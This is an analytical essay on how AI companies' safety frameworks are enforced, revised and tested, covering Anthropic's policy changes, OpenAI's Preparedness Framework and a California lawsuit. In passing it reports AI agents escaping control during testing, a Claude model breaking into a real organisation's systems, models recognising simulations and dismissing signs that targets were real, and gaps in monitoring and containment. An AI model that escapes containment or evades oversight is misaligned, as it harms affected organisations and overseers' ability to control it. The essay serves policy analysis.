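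The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with information that was already public.

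The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct, which the state has yet to prove. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General.

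If the state succeeds, a safety promise could have legal consequences even when no AI law makes it binding. The unfair competition claim depends on whether OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, so a company might face a claim over a blog post as well as over a formal framework. The public nuisance claim goes further because it depends on the danger OpenAI allegedly created, not only on what it promised. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blamed the break-in on a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

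### Whether legal force makes promises vaguer

A law that lets companies write their own rules, then punishes them for breaking those rules, gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to finish a safety test within 14 days and takes 17, while another promises to test "promptly" and takes 60. The first company has broken its framework and the second may not have, even though the second company's model went untested for more than three times as long. The first company's lawyers would probably advise replacing the 14-day deadline with "promptly" in the next version.

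There is little evidence so far that SB 53 has had this effect, partly because many frameworks were vague before it applied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The study found many elements missing or under-specified. Anthropic had also decided in 2024 that it needed more flexibility, at a time when the only penalty for finishing a test three days late was having to admit the delay.

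OpenAI's legal framework contains a specific system of tiers, which allowed the Midas Project to notice that the tiers were missing. But OpenAI keeps the commitments meant to satisfy the law separate from its Preparedness Framework, which it described as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. This separation lets a company make ambitious voluntary promises without risking a fine each time it falls short, but it may also make the promises people care about most the hardest to enforce. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, it relied on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could now reply that SB 53 applies only to the newer legal framework, though the lawsuit suggests that the state has other ways to act on a broken promise.

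Lawmakers could reduce the reward for vague wording by requiring certain details, such as a deadline for each assessment and a definition of deployment. But a deadline is harder to correct in a statute than in a company policy, and the companies' first attempts at such numbers did not last long. Courts and regulators could also interpret an unclear promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with standard contracts. OpenAI would then have had a strong reason to clarify its sentence about autonomy before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

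## How frameworks are revised, and how to tell correction from retreat

A company can also end a dispute about what its framework requires by changing the framework. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", but in 2025 it introduced the same policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protections. The two descriptions are compatible only if the company amends the policy to correct mistakes and not to escape obligations, which was an unexamined assumption in the early frameworks.

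### Who can change the rules

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose framework amendments to the board, which must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but can overrule it. The company records each change in a public changelog, and its August 2026 Risk Report has a section on changes since the previous report.

Anthropic publishes redlines, copies with every change marked, for smaller amendments. It lists them for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but without one, readers got the least help with the biggest changes. The changelog has eleven entries for version 2.0 and only a sentence and a link for version 3.0.

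Since February 2026, many of Anthropic's plans have been in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is easier to change. The policy contains no approval procedure for the Roadmap. Anthropic promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't meet it.

A change to OpenAI's framework presumably takes the same route as a release decision, from the Safety Advisory Group to the leadership. Between December 2023 and August 2026, OpenAI published one new version of its framework, while Anthropic published eight of its own. Frequent amendments fix errors quickly but are hard for outsiders to follow, whereas rare ones leave known errors in place, such as OpenAI's unclear sentence about autonomy.

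### Twenty-nine changes to Anthropic's policy

The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lists 29 changes since the original, not counting corrections to style, terminology and typos. A simple way to sort them is to compare what the old and new texts require. A change that only removes requirements is loosening, and one that only adds them is tightening. A change that does both is mixed, and one that does neither is clarifying.

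| Kind of change | Number | Changes, with the version that introduced them |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | 4 | New meaning of "ASL" (2.0); use of staff feedback on Risk Reports, freedom to pause at any time (3.1); dividing an outside review among several reviewers (3.4) |
| Tightening | 8 | Automated-research threshold, Capability and Safeguards Reports, more internal and outside scrutiny (2.0); threshold for helping state weapons programmes (2.1); the trust's power to request outside reviews, its power to approve reviewers, regular briefings for it (3.2); disclosure of redactions (3.4) |
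| Loosening | 8 | Autonomous replication as a checkpoint, six-month testing interval, narrower ASL-2 security (2.0); more insiders excluded from ASL-3 security (2.2); fewer updates between Risk Reports (3.3); harder research threshold, fewer staff with the unredacted Risk Report, 30-day coverage date (3.4) |
| Mixed | 9 | A reasoned case instead of preset tests, general testing rules instead of the sixfold buffer, outcomes instead of listed safeguards, separate rules for trusted users (2.0); division of the research threshold, a promise to review thresholds instead of defining the next level's tests (2.1); the complete rewrite (3.0); reworded research threshold (3.1); reworded novel-weapons threshold (3.3) |

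The hardest cases, which count as mixed, are those in which Anthropic replaced a number or a list with a general standard. Version 2.0, for example, dropped a rule about using 1 percent of a model's training computation for elicitation and instead required testers to match the effort the company expects from real attackers. Testers could now use less than 1 percent, but they could also use more and still fail the new standard.

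The company's own label for a change does not affect how it is sorted. One entry for version 2.0 begins with "Clarified", but it also records that Anthropic removed a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. Anthropic's explanation, that these models had not reached dangerous thresholds, may be a good reason, but the change still removed a requirement.

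In the changelog for version 3.3, Anthropic says only that it "refines" its approach to updates between Risk Reports. The company now compares a newly released model with every model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in system cards, rather than only those in its last Risk Report, so fewer releases require a published discussion. This appears to loosen the framework, though the change is sensible if the earlier analysis was good.

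The equal totals for tightening and loosening don't mean much. The trust's new powers and briefings could count as one change, and the February 2026 rewrite counts as one although it mattered more than most of the others combined. Six of the eight tightening changes concern reports, reviews and oversight, and the other two added thresholds that no model had yet reached. None required a new safeguard for a model already in use. Half of the loosening changes narrowed a protection or made one harder to trigger. The text has thus moved from requiring Anthropic to protect its models towards requiring it to explain how it protects them. But in practice the company's protections became much stronger over the same period, above all when it switched on ASL-3.

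### Four tests

A loosening change can still correct a real mistake. Four questions help to tell a correction from a retreat, in which a company gives up a requirement because meeting it has become inconvenient:

- Was a model about to trigger the rule? Staff have the strongest motive to find fault with a rule just before it costs them something. But many flaws also become visible only then, so a "yes" is a reason to look harder at the change and not a verdict.
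- Did the company state its reason before the pressure arose? If so, it can't have invented the reason for the occasion.
- Did the change also cost the company something? A company that only wants relief is unlikely to give itself new work in the same amendment.
- Did the company add equivalent protection against the same danger? A report describing a weak lock is useful, but it does not replace a strong one.

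A change can fail all four tests and still be right. But outsiders then have little besides the company's word to go on, so the company has to explain the change especially well.

### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and switched on ASL-3.

The footnote described attackers that ASL-3 security did not have to stop. Anthropic had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. In version 2.2, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

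Anthropic gave separate reasons for its two kinds of threshold. For biological weapons, it worried about many people getting an unguarded model, which it thought more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. For automated research, it worried mainly about an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which does not require stealing the weights.

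The argument about sabotage is sound, because security against theft does little to stop a model that is already inside the company. The argument about weapons is weaker. A thief who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix this afterwards as it can fix a jailbreak. Even a small number of employees capable of theft could pose a substantial risk. If there were 100 of them, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 10 percent. These numbers are invented and may be far too high, but Anthropic published no estimate of its own.

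The change does badly on all four tests. A model was about to trigger the rule. Anthropic published its reasons together with the change, and its earlier plans had pointed in the other direction. In October 2024, it had described plans for an insider threat programme, a rule requiring several people to authorise access to weights, and simulated insider attacks. The amendment required no new work from the company and added no protection in exchange. Anthropic could still carry out the 2024 plans, which were never binding, but it no longer had to show that they would stop a skilled employee.

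Some of this was probably an attempt to settle the disagreement among staff about whether ASL-3 security had to stop skilled insiders. If so, Anthropic could instead have activated ASL-3, admitted that it did not yet meet the insider requirement, and set a date for meeting it. This would not have made the model any safer on the day of release, but it would have kept the requirement in place.

### The longer testing interval

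Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024, just after missing a deadline by three days. The three-month interval had left testers short of time, but no model yet needed ASL-3, so Anthropic was not changing the rule to get a model released.

Anthropic only said publicly that the schedule was producing rushed tests when it changed the schedule, and the explanation would be more convincing if it had come earlier. However, the company also admitted that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. Testers in a hurry could be expected to make this kind of mistake, and a company looking for an excuse would have had little reason to publicise it.

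The revision also made each assessment more work, because staff now had to write a Capability Report and argue that a model was far enough from every threshold. Anthropic still required testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which partly made up for the longer interval between assessments. But it added no similar requirement for improvements made after a model's main training, where the longer interval left the biggest gap.

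This looks like a correction that went a little too far. A brief check every three months and a full assessment every six would have given the testers most of the time they needed without leaving later improvements unexamined for so long.

### Did version 3.0 break a promise?

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* notes that the company's original policy said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if its models outgrow its safety procedures. The article also quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

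In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making it harder for others to trust the company and for AI companies and governments to coordinate. A company may have strong reasons to withdraw a promise and still deserve to face consequences for it. thezvi thanks Anthropic for announcing openly and in advance that it would not keep its promises, but calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Because Anthropic can change the plan at any time, its value depends on trust, which the revision damaged.

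Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, after it had made the original promises, disputes that the company acted dishonourably. He says it always had the right to revise the policy, and always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that its commitments were binding. He says he would have argued for a far less ambitious first version if he had known that people would see later revisions as betrayals. He wants outsiders to judge each change on its merits, without assuming that loosening the policy is bad. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, since this revision took him about a year.

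Karnofsky is right that if people treat every relaxed rule as a betrayal, companies will write timid rules and hide their mistakes. But judging a change only on its merits overlooks the people who acted on the old text. A shop can stop accepting returns, but customers who bought something last week because they could return it have a fair complaint. Some people may have joined or supported Anthropic because of its commitment to pause. The company could have announced the change several months before it took effect, giving them time to object or leave.

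The policy's exception for reckless competitors doesn't settle the dispute either. It would have let Anthropic weaken its safeguards in certain circumstances, but Anthropic said those circumstances had not arisen. Anthropic instead used its general power to amend the policy. The company's procedure allowed this, but the revision still broke the promise that many people reasonably thought Anthropic had made.

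Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, have mixed views of Anthropic's revision. They think Anthropic gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and failed to correct it, so people may reasonably have less confidence in its new commitments. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own. But of the three options they compare, they prefer dropping the promise openly and adding other measures, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. Keeping the promise and pausing would have meant falling behind. Keeping the promise and using the exception when the time came would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the overall risk.

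The four tests also give a mixed result. Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the entry-level research threshold, and it dropped that threshold two weeks later. The thresholds that might have required a long pause were further away, though the company's leaders thought models could well reach them within two years. Anthropic's reason for the change, concern about competitors, had been part of the policy from the beginning. The company kept its existing protections and took on new work in the form of Risk Reports and the Roadmap, but these are not equivalent to a commitment to stop.

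One part of the revision does worse. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks, and references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, but the company had been actively assessing them. In January, a month before the rewrite, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems during a test, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. The company could not have cited the incident in its revision, but a written reason for removing cyber operations would at least have given people something to reconsider once the incident became known.

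The argument was still going on in October 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode included version 3.0 in a list of decisions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. Calvin also objected that Anthropic's separate legal compliance framework contains no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including strict filtering of biological content, a delay in releasing Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that these choices came at substantial cost. The choices are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but they don't show that it will do so when a written rule requires it.

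### What Anthropic has done without the promise

Anthropic has met some of the goals that replaced its old commitments. By April 2026, it had launched its ambitious security research projects, though the goal only required it to start them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met a harder goal in October, almost three months early, which was to outdo its bug bounty programme with an automated system. It compared the system with bug bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic keeps old goals and their original wording on a public page, so readers can check whether it has quietly lowered one.

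Anthropic has also slowed down voluntarily. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would postpone the main training of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

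The delay supports Karnofsky's view that a company can be cautious without binding itself in advance. But Anthropic chose both the length of the delay and the standard for ending it. Under the old commitment, outsiders could at least have asked which required safeguard was missing and whether it was ready yet.

Anthropic may revise its policy again. On November 2, it warned investors that it might soon meet its automated-research threshold and might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a daily news briefing. Eight days later, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold.

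This timing would make any rewrite of the research rules suspect, and the rules are unclear on an important point. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. It must also delay development if it has a clear lead with such a model and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. In November, Anthropic said that the overall trend met the threshold but, as Zinner notes, that its newest released model did not, so it is unclear whether either duty applies. Amending the policy so that both duties apply once the trend meets the threshold would be a correction, but deciding that they apply only when a single model crosses it would relax the rules just as they were about to take effect.

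### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, citing the break-in at Hugging Face and the early results for Astra as signs of growing risk. Most of the existing text dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

It is less clear who is rewriting the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI began the rewrite just after breaking up the group with the most experience of applying the old framework.

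OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes protections for each stage of a model's life, from closed environments during research to monitoring after release.

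The September post suggests where the new framework may be heading. OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear companies make. This requirement would apply much earlier than most current safeguards, many of which OpenAI requires only for release. But OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration and its own proposals as initial guidelines. OpenAI would also need to find someone independent to judge whether an argument is good enough, a problem Anthropic already has.

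So far, OpenAI's rewrite looks more like a correction than a retreat, because the company applied its old rule to Astra before changing it and accepted costly pauses and extra monitoring. But it has not yet written its stricter practice into the framework, so it could relax that practice without amending anything. The new version will have to make clear whether OpenAI still promises to halt development when a model reaches the Critical level without adequate safeguards, whether the monitoring it introduced in 2026 becomes a requirement, and whether it must protect its models during tests. Until that version is published, outsiders can hold the company only to the current framework, which OpenAI has already said it needs to replace.

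## What could have been foreseen and what only practice showed

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the company said it had learned a great deal from using the policy for more than two years. That is a fair explanation for a revision if the company had to use the framework to discover the flaw, but a less convincing one if somebody had already pointed it out. Anthropic, its advisers and its critics all wrote about scaling policies in 2023 and early 2024, and many of their warnings were specific enough to compare with what happened later.

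### Early warnings

Anthropic included several warnings in the first version of its policy, published on September 19, 2023. It compared the policy to "building the airplane while flying it", because staff would have to follow some rules before they could write others. It expected serious evaluations to take a lot of time, and said nobody could yet put an upper limit on what a model can do. It guessed that security for ASL-4 models would need new research and several years of planning. Since Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, this implied a pause of several years if capable models came quickly. A careful reader could have seen this problem when the policy was published, and it led the company to drop the promise in 2026.

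METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on the policy. A week after its release, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) warned that it might not be possible to build tests that reliably catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. METR also described how cautious developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested an exception that would let a cautious developer continue in this case if it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and had told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. The problem of competition was therefore known from the start.

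In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (October 25, 2023), simeon_c objected that the thresholds had no probabilities attached. Anthropic had called some dangers "unlikely", which could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. METR's example of a biology threshold was that most people with a life sciences degree could do the work of a specialist, and simeon_c asked whether it would be fine if only 10 percent could. simeon_c also disliked METR's exception, calling it a "white knight clause", because every company believes it is one of the responsible ones. The later argument over Anthropic's promise to pause centered on this same point.

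Supporters saw problems too. Paul Christiano, who did much of the early thinking behind these policies, welcomed Anthropic's version in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (autumn 2023) but called its evaluations extremely rough. He also wanted independent oversight of changes to the policy, which Anthropic could make as long as it published them and its board approved.

In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue from the same autumn, one participant called the undefined ASL-4 rules an IOU and gave a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would describe ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years, provided that no model triggered ASL-3 first. The other roughly agreed, but worried about the remaining 40 percent, in which people stopped pressing Anthropic and the rules never came. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, before the two years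 were up, so the forecast can't strictly be scored. But the outcome was close to what the second participant feared, since the company wrote some higher thresholds, left the matching safeguards largely undefined and then gave up the plan.

The most detailed criticism, *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, March 11, 2024), compared Anthropic's policy with UK government guidance. One of Anthropic's provisional criteria for ASL-4 was that a model adds as much risk of misuse in some field as already exists without AI. Nobody knows that existing risk precisely, so a company could pick whichever estimate suited it. Anderson-Samways and colleagues preferred a fixed limit. They found that the maximum risk other industries tolerate for accidents killing at least 1,000 people ranges from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion a year. They put the existing risk of a biological catastrophe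 at perhaps one in 100 a year. A model that added that much risk would add 100 times the highest risk that any of these industries tolerates.

A fixed limit would have been clearer, but no easier to test against. Anthropic could not tell whether a trial result of 2.53 was really below 2.8, so it could hardly have shown that a risk was below one in 10,000. The warning about baselines was still a good one, because the same difficulty came back in 2026, when Anthropic defined its research threshold by the progress it would expect without AI.

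Some predictions were poor or still can't be judged. One participant in the dialogue thought that reasonably good tests for both ASL-3 and ASL-4 should be possible, which now looks too optimistic. simeon_c asked some forecasters and researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and got answers of up to 5 percent. Anthropic has had ASL-3 models in use for about 18 months. Even if 5 percent were right, the chance of surviving those 18 months would be about 93 percent, so our survival is almost no evidence against the estimate.

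### What Anthropic knew after eight months

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 20, 2024) already contains many of the reasons the company later gave for changing its rules. Parts of the policy were ambiguous, and very specific requirements were unlikely to last where research questions were still open. Trials with human participants took a long time, and experts disagreed about which biological and chemical risks mattered most. It was often hard to say in advance what safeguards a model would need, or even how to judge whether they worked.

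Anthropic also explained why elicitation has no natural end point. Testers can give a model better instructions, better tools or extra training, but at some stage they are teaching it the dangerous skill instead of testing for it. An internal team whose job was to attack the company's own safety work had already said that the tests of Claude 3 Opus might have under-elicited the model. Its comments went to the board, and Anthropic summarised them for the US Department of Commerce. The board had therefore known about this kind of problem for months when the company admitted in its October 2024 self-review that some tests had lacked basic techniques.

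Anthropic wrote that it specified worrying test results in advance so that commercial pressure would not tempt it to relax its standards, and it accepted that the resulting thresholds might be crude or arbitrary. In October it replaced them with a reasoned case for each model. Anthropic had learned a lot from eight months of practice about how crude the thresholds were, but nothing that made commercial pressure less of a worry. That pressure could also influence a reasoned case more easily than a threshold set in advance.

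### Sorting the gaps

One way to classify a gap is by the easiest method that would have revealed it, whether or not anyone used that method. The easiest is to read the framework carefully and apply it to invented cases. The next is a rehearsal, in which staff run the procedure or a simulation of it before anything depends on the result. The remaining gaps could be revealed only by real operation or by events outside the company.

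| Gap | Closest earlier warning | Cheapest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards defined above ASL-3 | Anthropic, September 2023 | Reading |
| Careful companies lose ground if they pause | METR, September 2023 | Reading |
| No independent check on changes to the rules | Christiano, autumn 2023 | Reading |
| Unclear terms, such as "publicly deploy" | Anthropic, May 2024, in general terms | Reading |
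| Too little time for good tests | Anthropic, September 2023, in general terms | Rehearsal |
| A trial too imprecise to settle the threshold | Anthropic, May 2024, on the size of trials | Rehearsal |
| Classifiers missing on contractor platforms | Anthropic, September 2023, on monitoring internal use | Rehearsal |
| Test environments open to the internet | Anthropic, May 2024, on handling such tests | Rehearsal |
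| New models arriving before laboratory trials end | Anthropic, May 2024, on slow trials | Operation |
| Models explaining away signs that their targets were real | Anthropic, September 2023, on escape during internal use | Operation |
| Slow government action | simeon_c, October 2023 | Outside events |

Readers could have found some gaps in the frameworks before developers applied them to a model. They could have asked whether giving a few large companies access counts as public deployment, or whether OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment apply to a model that can't act alone for long. They could also have noticed that some rules begin only at release. In its 2023 example, METR wrote that a developer unable to stop a model from helping with biological weapons should not deploy it even internally, whereas OpenAI's later framework required protections against that misuse only for external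 release. But many words in a framework could turn out to be unclear, and practice showed which of them mattered.

The imprecise trial belongs under rehearsal because Anthropic could have simulated it with made-up scores before recruiting anyone. With the trial's control score and margin of error, any score from 57 to 83 percent (a ratio of about 2.3 to 3.3) would have left it unclear whether a model had reached the 2.8 line. Staff might still have gone ahead, since halving the margin takes roughly four times as many participants, but they would have known that a clear answer was unlikely.

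The contractor platforms are the most frustrating case because Anthropic had already thought of the need for logging. Its 2023 list of ASL-3 measures included logging all internal use for at least 30 days, with red-teaming and training among the examples. Staff were also supposed to watch the logs for models that unexpectedly tried to act in the real world. In 2024, the company replaced most of the list with required outcomes. Whatever the rule said by 2025, sending a harmless test message through each platform would have exposed the gap.

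The open internet connection is a similar case. In May 2024, Anthropic wrote that a person should review a model's tool use whenever a test involved the open internet. That precaution alone would not have been enough in 2026, because staff wrongly believed the tests had no internet access. They also needed to check whether that was true, which takes a few minutes.

Anthropic could not have reliably learned from a rehearsal how the models would behave once they were online, because the models can recognise a simulation, as they did when the company recreated the incidents. Similarly, OpenAI needed Astra itself to find out which parts of its containment software Astra could break.

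The problem with laboratory trials was partly foreseeable. Anthropic knew they were slow and could have estimated how long one would take, but it could not have known in 2023 that by 2026 it would introduce a major new model about every two months. Practice also brought some good news that people could not have learned from reading alone, most importantly that the ASL-3 classifiers were affordable.

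Most rows in the table fall under reading or rehearsal, but hindsight makes these problems look easier to foresee than they were. Someone who lists thirty possible problems will usually have named the five that occurred, but a company can't prepare equally for all thirty. Staff also can't work out which test to fix from a general warning that tests are rough. Still, the checks for the contractor platforms and the internet connection took so little effort that Anthropic didn't need to predict which would matter.

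### Research on implementation

Political scientists have long studied why sensible plans fail once people start carrying them out. The classic case is in Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973). In 1966, a US federal agency set out to create jobs for unemployed people in Oakland, California, by paying for public works. The money was available and hardly anybody opposed the idea, but years later the programme had produced few jobs. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements that the programme needed. Even if each had a 99 percent chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all 70 would be only about one half.

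The arithmetic fits AI safeguards well. Suppose customers, staff and contractors reach a model by 20 different routes, and engineers have a 98 percent chance of setting up the classifier correctly on each. The chance of a mistake on at least one route is about one in three. Pressman and Wildavsky's advice to design programmes with fewer steps also applies. If the classifier runs everywhere unless someone deliberately removes it, engineers have fewer chances to forget it.

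Their account fits less well in another respect. In Oakland the trouble came from many organisations with different priorities, and everyone could see that the buildings weren't finished. The chief executive of an AI company can order a classifier installed, but can't see that it is missing, because the model works without it.

Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel distinguish work as imagined, meaning what the procedure describes, from work as done. Workers constantly adjust procedures to conditions the writers did not expect, and these adjustments are often why things go right. Anthropic's staff made such an adjustment when they replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with better ones, though the policy named the old ones. On this view, the company should find out about such departures and learn why they happened, rather than punish them.

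That attitude suits an honest engineer with a badly written test much better than it suits a release decision. A nurse who takes a shortcut is probably trying to do the job well, because nurses and the hospital both want the patient to live. But a safety framework exists partly because staff who want to release a model may be tempted to misjudge the danger, so a shortcut may be exactly what the rule was meant to prevent.

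A third idea is planned adaptation. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used the term in a 2010 article for regulation in which the regulator revises rules as knowledge improves and also works to produce that knowledge. For example, US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards at least every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee.

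Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble the air quality reviews because they appear on a schedule and force the company to collect evidence. But the air quality committee doesn't work for the polluters, whereas the executives who propose changes to Anthropic's policy also run the company it restricts. Knowledge about soot also accumulates, because its effect on human lungs is the same from one review to the next, while an AI company may have replaced its models several times before it finishes learning about one of them.

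### The case for early practice

METR argued in 2023 that voluntary policies would give the world "practice" for later rules. Developers could change a policy much faster than a legislature can change a law, outsiders could compare and criticise the results, and regulators could eventually hire the people who had done the work. Christiano similarly argued that many kinds of regulation would need procedures and experience that did not yet exist.

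The argument is strongest when models are still weak, because mistakes do little harm then. Anthropic's late round of tests in its first year harmed nobody, and it led the company to look at how rushed its testing had become. The same rush with a model like Astra could have been much more serious.

Some skills also come only from doing the work. By May 2024, about 8 percent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related areas. The company expected ASL-3 security to change every part of its employees' daily work, so the security team spent a lot of time with researchers looking for controls that would not slow them down too much. One control required several people to authorise access to a model's weights. Staff accepted it fairly readily because they were already used to reviewing one another's work, which an outsider drafting the rule could not have known.

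Companies' use of these frameworks has also given lawmakers a model to copy. Anthropic points to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act, all of which deal with frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. simeon_c had feared that companies would instead persuade lawmakers that a weak framework was enough. One reader replied that new chances to legislate would keep coming as AI grew more important to the economy.

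Both have been partly right so far. The laws exist, but they mainly require developers to publish a framework and follow it, which the leading companies were already supposed to be doing. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an early defender of the policies wrote that the case for them had always depended heavily on them becoming regulation, and that people should now have less confidence in it.

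### Why practice is not enough

A company learns about its safety framework by working under it, which makes overly strict rules easier to notice than weak ones. When a rule is too strict, staff complain, customers leave and releases slip, but when it is too weak, usually nothing happens, at least for a while. Even honest managers will therefore collect far more evidence that their rules are too strict than that they are too weak. Anthropic concluded after its framework's first year that it needed more flexibility. That may have been correct, but a company in its position would probably have reached the same conclusion even if it were wrong.

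Experience is also a poor guide to rare disasters. simeon_c pointed out that aviation became safe over decades of crashes, and that anyone who relies on the same process for AI should admit that they expect large accidents. The nuclear industry couldn't risk learning that way. US regulators require reactor designs whose calculated chance of core damage is at most one in 10,000 a year. Establishing that with 95 percent confidence from experience alone would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. Engineers instead estimate how often each part fails and work out which combinations of failures would be dangerous.

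simeon_c wanted AI companies to do something similar, using forecasters and risk experts where data were missing. The difficulty, which simeon_c partly concedes, is that engineers know how a reactor works and nobody understands a large model nearly as well. An estimate built from guesses might be no better than Anthropic's trial. But it would at least have forced the company to say what "unlikely" meant, and people could have argued about the number before the model existed.

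Small failures can help if a company treats them as warnings. simeon_c quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose seals had eroded on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Managers took those flights as evidence that the erosion was tolerable, though it meant the equipment was not working as its designers expected. OpenAI's unplanned internet access in May 2026 was a similar warning, and the company restarted the tests.

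Lessons can also come too slowly. OpenAI had only one unclear sentence about long-range autonomy to fix, but left it unamended for the five months before the Hugging Face break-in. At the illustrative rates used for Anthropic's old testing schedule, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold in five months, or 6-fold if progress is twice as fast. The second figure is as large as Anthropic's former safety buffer.

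### Rehearsals, trial reports and outside reviews

After drafting a safety framework, a company can rehearse it instead of waiting for live failures to expose the gaps. In 2023, Anthropic promised to document and test its internal safety procedures, including how it would pause training and restrict access to a model. Staff could go further and take an invented model, such as Heron, through the whole framework. They could suppose that some partners get Heron six weeks before everyone else, that a test result falls just below the threshold, and that an engineer notices strange network traffic on a Friday evening. They would then write Heron's system card and check which required parts were missing.

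Such an exercise would probably have caught the missing risk tiers in OpenAI's system cards and the confusion over early access to Mythos. It might also have shown that a worrying report from one team could fail to reach the company's leaders. But it can't reveal dangers that its organisers never imagine. People may also behave better in a drill than on an ordinary day, though not announcing the drill helps with this.

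Trial reports, such as Anthropic's pilot sabotage report on Opus 4, test a new procedure on a real model whose risks are probably low. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists its review of that pilot alongside a plan to assess whole companies rather than single models. This change was useful because a company's monitoring and internal habits affect every model it runs.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16. Anthropic could not have told METR about the January break-in by a Claude model, because it did not yet know about it. An outside review that relies on asking the company questions can improve the company's reasoning, but it will tend to miss problems the company doesn't know about.

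### Reviewers inside the company

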